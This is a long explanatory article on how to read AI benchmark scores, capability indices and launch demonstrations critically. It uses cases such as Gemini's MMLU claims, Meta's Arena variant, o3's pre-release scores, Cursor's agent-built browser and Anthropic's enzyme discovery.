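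Another problem is that the translation rows depend on whether blocked requests are counted. Gemini Pro's service blocked some requests. Its translations were slightly better than GPT-3.5's on the requests it answered, but far worse when the blocked ones were included. For MMLU, the team switched off the safety filters that users can control. With the filters on, Gemini Pro responded to more than 95% of questions in most subjects, but only 85% of those about moral scenarios and 28% of those about human sexuality. Someone studying what the model knows should leave blocked requests out, but a customer choosing a translation service should count them, because they produce no translation, whatever the reason.

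### Settings and newer models

Chan, a safety researcher, found a milder case of Google's mismatch at OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it listed the model's MMLU score with step-by-step reasoning, 88.7%, beside rivals' scores without it. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as its rivals, which reduces its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4.

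Reasoning models have made some older prompting tricks obsolete. *From Medprompt to o1*, a follow-up by Microsoft researchers, found that OpenAI's o1-preview largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, even without special prompting. Adding worked examples made o1-preview worse, so a tester who gave both models five examples to be fair would have handicapped the newer one.

Other settings still matter, including some that seem trivial. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began to accept one more way of wording an answer to multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the change raised Meta's new Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the Intelligence Index but the larger Llama 4 Maverick, also new, only from 49 to 50, nearly halving the gap between them.

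The token budget can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's reasoning models have effort levels, which control how many tokens they use to reason. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the first version of the test. The smaller o4-mini went from 21% at low effort to 42% at medium, about the same as o3 at low effort. On the harder second version, where both models scored under 3%, o4-mini at medium effort cost $0.23 per task and o3 at low effort cost $1.22.

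Tools and scaffolds affect 2026 models just as unevenly. In Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3 and its rivals, tools changed a ranking on one benchmark, while changing the scaffold made little difference on another, so no standard correction will convert scores from one setting to another. Developers now state some settings. For example, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 37.5% "without the usage of any tools".

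### The case for strong settings

A test meant to find the most a model can do should use every technique that helps, so simple settings are not always more honest. Safety evaluators need such a test because a malicious user can also sample many answers and refine the prompt, and a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. Analysts judging how far a laboratory has got need one too. On this view, Google was right to report 90.04%, but it should not have put a rival's five-example score next to it.

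The argument holds only if every model gets the same treatment, which is hard to arrange because the same prompt can favor one model, as Google's routing did, or handicap another, as worked examples did with o1-preview. It would be better for testers to put equal effort into finding each model's best settings, under a common limit on tokens or money, and to publish that limit with the score. They would also need access to every model, and neither Microsoft nor the Carnegie Mellon team had access to Gemini Ultra.

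A benchmark table should list a simple baseline score beside the maximum score. Microsoft recommends starting with a simple baseline before adding more expensive methods, even in the post announcing its own record. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the result depends on the tester's work, and the baseline is usually closer to what ordinary users will see.

### Whether the tested model is the released one

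A model's name can cover several versions. Microsoft's reply to Google also put GPT-4 far ahead of Gemini Ultra on the mathematics test MATH (68.42% to 53.2%) and the programming test HumanEval (87.8% to 74.4%). Google had listed GPT-4 at 52.9% and 67.0%. Microsoft had used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. Its post was about prompting, so a reader would naturally credit the prompts for the higher scores, but Chan read Microsoft's code and found no special prompting for these tests.

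Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024. It compared the model with OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Chan found that Claude scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. He still thought Claude 3 was slightly better in practice, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deceit. Developers often update models without publishing new scores, so even a careful rival may have only old scores to cite.

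Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a more serious case, because the version with the headline score was never the one on offer. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Arena (then LMArena), where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. This put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena converts votes into scores on a scale where a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction

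1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Meta disclosed in small print that the model on Arena was an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation. Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized, and tightened its rules (The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025)). Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

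A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on Arena. That explains why the variant existed, but not why Meta cited its score when launching another model. Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

### Choosing the best of many variants

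Even when the released model matches the tested one, the developer may have picked it from many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) used Arena contests from January to March 2025 to identify 27 private variants that Meta had tested before launching Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena published no scores for the variants that the companies didn't release.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's true performance, because some of the variation between scores is luck. Suppose a developer submits N identical models whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ points. The best score will exceed the true value by about 1.5σ on average if N is 10, 2σ if N is 27, and 2.25σ if N is 50.

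Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 such copies would have scored around 20 points too high by luck alone. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

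LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the two copies' scores didn't really disagree, because their margins overlapped. It puts the benefit of testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in after release. It also criticizes a simulation in the study that showed gains of 100 points or more, because the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. The formula above supports Arena on this point. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which would require spreads of roughly 65 and 27 points, neither of them measured on Arena.

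An eleven-point lead gives a model only about a 51.6% chance of winning each contest. But luck accounts for just part of the advantage, because variants really differ and a developer who tries 27 of them can find the one that voters like best. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers identify their best models. The practice serves developers who want to please users, but it misleads readers who take the score as a measure of general capability. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive this gives companies to game the ranking, or the information everyone loses when the other scores stay private.

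Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena depends on its reputation for fairness. Arena did agree that if a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it will label the released model's score provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. It is therefore useful to ask how many variants were tested when an Arena score leads an announcement, as a score of 1501 did for Gemini 3 Pro.

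### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with record scores on two difficult tests and released it the following April. Both sets of scores fell.

The first test was FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the announcement that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could solve over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". In Epoch AI's own test, the released model solved about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The public remembered the higher score. The model, the amount of computing and the set of problems had all changed between the two tests, so any of them could have contributed to the gap.

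The second test was ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize ran both versions.

| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

The o3 preview's high-compute run used 172 times as much compute as its low-compute run and scored 12 points higher (ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model that had less compute for each answer and was tuned for chat and other products. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The scored puzzles were not public, but training on so many of the same type may well have helped.

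The December scores, which ARC Prize had verified, were sound evidence of what OpenAI could do with a great deal of computing. An analyst who read them as a forecast of the product would have badly overestimated it. The scores were therefore more useful for locating the frontier than for advising a customer.

### Who chose the benchmarks

Google announced that Gemini Ultra had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, all of which Google had selected. Developers generally produce their own launch tables. They pick the tests, run their own models and often decide how to present the rivals, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. Google's selection was at least broad, and its table showed Gemini Ultra clearly losing to GPT-4 on the common-sense test HellaSwag.

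A missing test can be informative. Chan noticed that OpenAI's post for GPT-4o used only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's post for Claude 3, and a different subset from its own earlier post for GPT-4. He wondered whether GPT-4o had lost on the others. This is only a suspicion, since a developer may also drop a test because it is too easy or too expensive. A reader can check for missing tests in a few minutes by comparing a company's new table with its last one.

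Reporting only an average score can hide as much about a model as choosing which tests to report. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's older code-davinci-002 scored 65%, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. Chan argues that those abilities made it the more useful model. Capability indices combine many benchmarks into one number, which reduces the influence of any one developer's choice of tests but still hides each model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

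### Whether the questions were public

A model that has seen a test's questions during training can score well by remembering them, a problem called contamination. Google found that even a little training on related material can raise a score. It gave Gemini Ultra one hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched the public training set of the HellaSwag benchmark, but not on the questions used for scoring. Before the extra training, Ultra scored 87.8% with ten worked examples, behind GPT-4's 95.3%. Afterward, it scored 96.0% with one example, ahead of GPT-4's 92.3%.

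Google disclosed the higher score in the text of its report but put only the lower one in its comparison table. It left out another test, LAMBADA, because of leaks into its training data. It also wrote a new programming test, Natural2Code, from material that had never been on the web. Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 7.4 points on the public HumanEval and by 1.0 on Natural2Code. Contamination may not explain the difference, because the GPT-4 scores came from different dates. OpenAI reported the HumanEval score at GPT-4's launch, while Google itself tested GPT-4 on Natural2Code that November.

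Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can help almost as much as training on the benchmark's own. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in Arena's style. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge in place of human voters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Arena. Still, it suggests that specialized practice can raise scores in a way that a search for copied questions would miss.

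Outsiders can rarely prove contamination. After the Llama 4 launch, a rumor spread that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed early technical problems for the models' uneven quality. Nobody outside Meta could determine whether the rumor was true without the training data.

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy, but calling them "held-out" means little unless the reader knows who can still see them. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after contributors complained that they hadn't known. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had promised, though only verbally, not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept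 a separate set private as a check (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise.

Public tests also stop separating frontier models from weaker ones, either through contamination or because models can answer nearly every question. MMLU had reached that point by 2026. Sarvam AI's largest model, which was far from the frontier, scored higher on it than the 90.0% that Google had presented in 2023 as a historic first. A high score on such a test can't show whether a model memorized the answers or worked them out, and in either case it is little evidence that the model is near the frontier.

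### How large the uncertainty is

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a score has a margin of error even if everything else is in order. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 90% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the 95% margin of sampling error is about half a percentage point. Gemini Ultra's 0.24-point lead over human experts is smaller than that, and so is the 0.06-point margin of Microsoft's record. The 2.7-point gaps between Gemini and GPT-4 under matching settings are much larger, so chance doesn't explain why their order reversed from one setting to the other.

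Small tests are much less precise. Google reported that Gemini Ultra solved 32% of 150 problems from recent American mathematics competitions and GPT-4 solved 30%. The difference is three problems, and the margin of error on each score is more than seven points. On ARC-AGI-1, with 100 scored puzzles, the margin is about ten points, so even o3's rise from 41% to 53% could partly be luck. Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their totals, because both face the same hard questions, but launch tables seldom include the results for each question.

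Missing answers add uncertainty that the formula leaves out. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out, and 82% of those were correct. Its score on all 100 could range from about 30%, if every missing answer is counted as wrong, to 93%, if every one is counted as right. Neither extreme is a sensible estimate, and neither is 82%, because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

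The formula is also valid only if the settings were right. Google's choice of method changed Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by more than six points, about twelve times the margin of error. Chan advises readers to ignore differences under one point, particularly when all the models score highly. A higher threshold would be wise when the settings differ.

Caution about chance can also lead someone to dismiss a real effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack and divided the work into five stages, from developing an idea to releasing the agent. Access to the model improved the experts' results at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, applied a correction that made the standard for statistical significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task and that the combined improvement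 was significant. A company has reason to treat small differences as real improvements when it launches a product but as noise when it runs a safety test.

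## Judging a launch demonstration

A launch demonstration usually shows one task, which the developer chose after seeing the result. An honest recording proves that the model did that task at least once. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and it may leave out how fast the model worked, what the work cost and how much people helped.

### "Hands-on with Gemini"

On December 6, 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In the video, someone drew pictures and played games while Gemini seemed to watch and chat in real time. As a squiggle turned into a duck, the model named each stage of the drawing and gave facts about ducks.

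The real process was slower and needed more preparation. Google's staff gave the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage, and the model replied in text. Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of the Gemini project, posted a recording of this a day later. In it the model took four to five seconds to reply, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023).

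*How it's Made*, a post by Chen (2023) on Google's developer blog, includes some of the prompts. Given only a photograph of a fist, Gemini answered "A person knocking on a wooden door." It recognized rock, paper, scissors when given all three hand positions together and the hint "it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, the team first gave the model a notation for the ball's position and two worked examples. Chen concedes that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right", because swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

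Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity." Someone who read that would still have assumed that Gemini could follow live video and speech. Google did explain on launch day that the demonstration used still images and typed prompts, but it did so in a developer blog, which reaches far fewer people than a launch video.

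Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the following week that the video was "completely real" and that "all the prompts and the model responses are real", as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Critics had mostly not disputed the responses. Her claim about the prompts is weaker, because Gizmodo's *Google Definitely Had Its ‘Hands-On’ That Gemini AI Demo* found that the actual prompts were longer and more careful than the ones in the video. The video is fair evidence that some version of Gemini could interpret a series of images with help, but not that it could hold a live conversation about a camera feed, which is what had impressed people.

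Android Authority concluded that only demonstrations before a live audience should be taken at face value. A live audience rules out editing, but a company can still rehearse many tasks and perform only the ones that worked.

### How failures disappear

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success to show is

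1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a developer who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to demonstrate (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88).

Trying different tasks has the same effect. If a developer tries 20 tasks once each, and the average success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 88% or higher. The audience then sees only a task that worked.

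Succeeding in at least one of k tries is very different from succeeding in all of them. Researchers call the two probabilities pass@k and pass^k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. The table gives both probabilities for 20 tries.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Practically zero |
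| 10% | 88% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 82% |

A demonstration can't distinguish the models in the last three rows, because all three would almost certainly produce one. They would be very different to work with. A mathematician who can recognize correct answers and discard the rest may be happy with a 50% success rate. A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices without supervision needs the model in the bottom row, or a better one.

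Real attempts at a task are often not independent. A model might always solve half of a set of tasks and never solve the other half. Its average success rate would be 50%, but retrying wouldn't help. This is one reason to test several tasks several times each.

Knowing the number of attempts still leaves a model's success rate uncertain. A model with a 5% success rate succeeds on its first try one time in 20, so even a truthful claim that it worked the first time doesn't rule out a rate that low. One success in 20 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

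Human help can hide failures within a single run, because the finished product looks the same with or without it. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time, it finishes the project on its own 0.8^10 ≈ 11% of the time. If an engineer checks every step and has the model retry once when it fails, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole project succeeds 66% of the time.

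### A browser built by agents

In January 2026 Cursor, a coding-software company, described an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents spent close to a week building a web browser called FastRender. Cursor put the browser's size at over a million lines of code in its post, while its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on social media that it had more than three million lines and a "from-scratch" rendering engine, and that "it kind of works". Fortune (2026) presented the project as one of the first in which AI had sustained complex, open-ended software work for a week without human guidance.

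Some agents planned the work and divided it into tasks, and others carried the tasks out. At the end of each cycle, a "judge" agent decided whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Because the judge was an AI agent, its approval was no substitute for an outsider trying the browser.

Cursor had published the code, and outsiders soon tried it. A writer on the blog emsh.cat tried to compile it into a program that runs, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. The writer also noticed that Cursor's post never claimed the browser worked. Readers could easily have inferred that it did from the video and the remark that building a browser from scratch is "extremely difficult".

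On a programmers' forum, the commenter nindalf noted that FastRender relied on existing software. This included html5ever and cssparser, which parse HTML and CSS and come from Servo, a browser project that Mozilla started, and rquickjs, which connects a program to an existing JavaScript engine. The use of html5ever contradicts Truell's post, which named HTML parsing among the parts written from scratch. But nindalf went too far in calling the whole thing "just servo", because parsing is only the first part of a browser's job, and borrowing a parser doesn't mean that the agents borrowed everything else.

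At least one version of the browser ran, despite the failure to compile. By January 23, Willison had tried it, posted screenshots and recorded an interview with Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it (Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). A fair reading is that Cursor's agents produced a rough, partly working browser with some borrowed components, and that "from scratch" was wrong.

Cursor mentioned "trillions of tokens". One trillion tokens would cost $300,000 at $0.30 per million, the lowest rate Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. Cursor used a different model, GPT-5.2, so this is only a rough guide to the cost.

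A smaller project a few days later made the number of agents look less important. One engineer working with one agent for three days produced 20,000 lines of code and what Willison called "a very solid basic renderer". Willison had expected the task to need elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines. Lines of code and numbers of agents are inputs, like parameter counts, and a large figure may only mean that the work was inefficient. But a talented engineer steered the small project, so it doesn't show that one agent could have done the job unattended.

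### Anthropic's enzyme system

The most disputed demonstration of 2026 was in biology. On September 23, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

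The system, which Anthropic named ART, has three parts. One is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The other two, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, sit beside the enzyme's gene. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic gave more detail about the search than most launch demonstrations include. The agents had a single brief to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to review (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). While reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted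 the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting.

Outsiders questioned how much of this Claude had done alone. In its announcement, Anthropic said its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but its technical report describes more involvement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes a passage about the phase after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Amodei wrote that the find was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's, which fits the technical report better than the announcement does. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such agents as good at "grunt work" under expert direction (Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern;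 who found it first?* (2026)).

The other dispute is about who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published any of this, but it had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he can't prove that his work was used. He thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests.

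Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. It credited Claude with noticing the repeats and the partner gene.

Whether Claude discovered the repeats first is a separate question from whether it discovered them independently. If Mestre's team saw them first and Claude knew nothing of their work, Anthropic loses priority, but the evidence of Claude's ability is as good as before. If the team's findings had reached the model, the search would have been partly recall. The session transcripts in the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the DNA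 sequence. That makes recall less likely, though outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule it out.

It also matters what Claude succeeded at, which was noticing something worth following up in a database too large for people to read. Scientists then had to start finding out what it was. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery lies in working out its function (Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026)). The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who reviewed the technical report, called the finding "genuinely intriguing", and he and the biologist can both be right.

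Outsiders can learn more from *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic's report on another biology project. It gives success rates for designs against 15 target proteins. The overall rate was above 20%, but rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. If Anthropic had reported only its best target, readers would have seen only the 90% rate. Anthropic also published the prompt.

### When one success is enough

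A low success rate can still be alarming when the ability is dangerous, because an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. In tests by Anthropic's red team, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials. Dismissing that rate as unreliable performance would be a serious mistake. If every target were equally vulnerable, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, though the chance for a given target could be much lower or higher because some are harder than others.

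One verified success also refutes the claim that no model can do something, if people agree on what the model did. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that a language model trained on genetic sequences had generated viable new bacteriophages. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes the novelty, comparing the model to one that trains on 134 copies of a famous poem and then gets credit for writing a close imitation. The writer still wants this line of research to stop. A lack of novelty may matter much less for judging a model's danger than for judging its inventiveness.

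Outside observers can verify some results themselves. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct regardless of how many attempts the model needed, but a reader still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem people care about. The check also doesn't show the cost or how much mathematicians contributed, so it can't establish how capable the model is on its own.

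### Questions to ask the developer

1. How many attempts did you make, on how many tasks, and how did you choose this one? Without an answer, the success rate is unknown.
2. What did you cut, shorten or speed up? An unedited recording or a full log is the best reply.
3. What exactly did the model receive? The answer should include hints, worked examples and the form of the input, such as still images in place of video.
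4. What did people do between the first prompt and the finished result? Choosing which output to pursue counts, as does restarting a stuck agent.
5. What did it cost, with the failures included? At a 10% success rate, one success costs ten times as much on average as one attempt.
6. Can outsiders run the same version on the same task? If they can, ten attempts are a good start. Ten successes out of ten would be strong evidence that the success rate on that task is above about 74%.

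## Comparing models on a common scale

An outsider can roughly estimate a model's success rate on one task by repeating the task ten times. Comparing two models more broadly requires tests that have been run on both, and there may be few. A model from 2023 scores close to zero on hard recent benchmarks, while a current model gets nearly everything right on benchmarks from 2023.

A capability index avoids some of these problems by estimating a single score for each model from many benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of tasks a model can complete. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic made a third kind of figure public by showing how their models' pretraining loss had changed over the years.

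### Putting models and questions on one scale

Capability indices borrow from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, two units raise it to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

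This is enough to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit above A. On a hard test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is one unit above B. Then C is two units above A and should score about 88% on the easy test. (The example treats all the questions in a test as equally difficult.)

Solving the formula for θ − δ gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a correct answer. A fixed gap between two models therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, uses a scale on which 200 points triple the odds. For a gap of 460 points, the factor is

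3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is.

| Weaker model's chance of success | Chance for a model 460 points higher |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

So the same 460-point gap can appear as a difference of 56 percentage points on one task and 9 on another. The stronger model's odds are 12 times as high, which doesn't make it 12 times as capable. Points on CAISI's scale don't convert into points on Arena's, because Arena's odds are those of winning a vote against another model. This is easy to miss because the scales look similar, with 400 points multiplying the odds by nine on CAISI's and by ten on Arena's.

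### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most published results are scores on whole benchmarks, not on single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the formula to them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, α is large, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A model half a unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 62% if α is 1 and 88% if α is 4.

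The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then found the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five researchers work there.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Two points therefore have to be fixed to define the scale, and Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores are meaningless, and a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. A gap in ECI also has no fixed meaning in odds, unlike a gap on CAISI's scale, because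 each benchmark has its own α.

Epoch AI published these scores, among many others, in data that run to early August 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 |
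| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, so the index gives hardly any reason to rank one above the other. V4-Pro scores nearly three points below GLM-5.2 on the index, although ranking by parameter count would put it well ahead, with 1.6 trillion to GLM-5.2's 753 billion.

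An index also lets an outsider convert a gap in scores into time. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year for earlier models. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or about four and a half months of progress at the current rate. Release dates give a similar answer, since GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to score higher than K3, came out on March 5, a little over four months before K3. But K3's interval is five points wide, so the lag could easily be two months longer or shorter.

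Flaws in the underlying scores also affect the index. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, using a consistent method, but took other scores from outside sources, which generally use different scaffolds for different models. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of these differences but does not eliminate it. Ho and colleagues also warn that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because so few models have done well on them yet.

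### Uneven models

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity, so it is useful to know how much error the assumption introduces.

The index ranking depends on which tests people happen to build and run. If model A has an ability of 2 in programming and 0 in reading maps, model B has the reverse, and half the benchmarks test each skill, both models get an index of about 1. On a programming test of difficulty 1, the index predicts a score of 50% for both, but A will score 73% and B 27%. If three quarters of the benchmarks test programming instead, A's index rises to about 1.5 and B's falls to about 0.5, although neither model has changed.

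Real models show a milder version of this. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. A single number summarizes most models well on most tests, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two models with close scores for a particular job.

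The choice of tests also affects estimates of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on the first three sped up two- to threefold with the arrival of reasoning models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because its results cover only about a year before reasoning models. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so a rate of 14 points a year may overstate progress on other kinds of work.

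A trend in the best score can also hide which company is responsible for it. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately in a late-2026 comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

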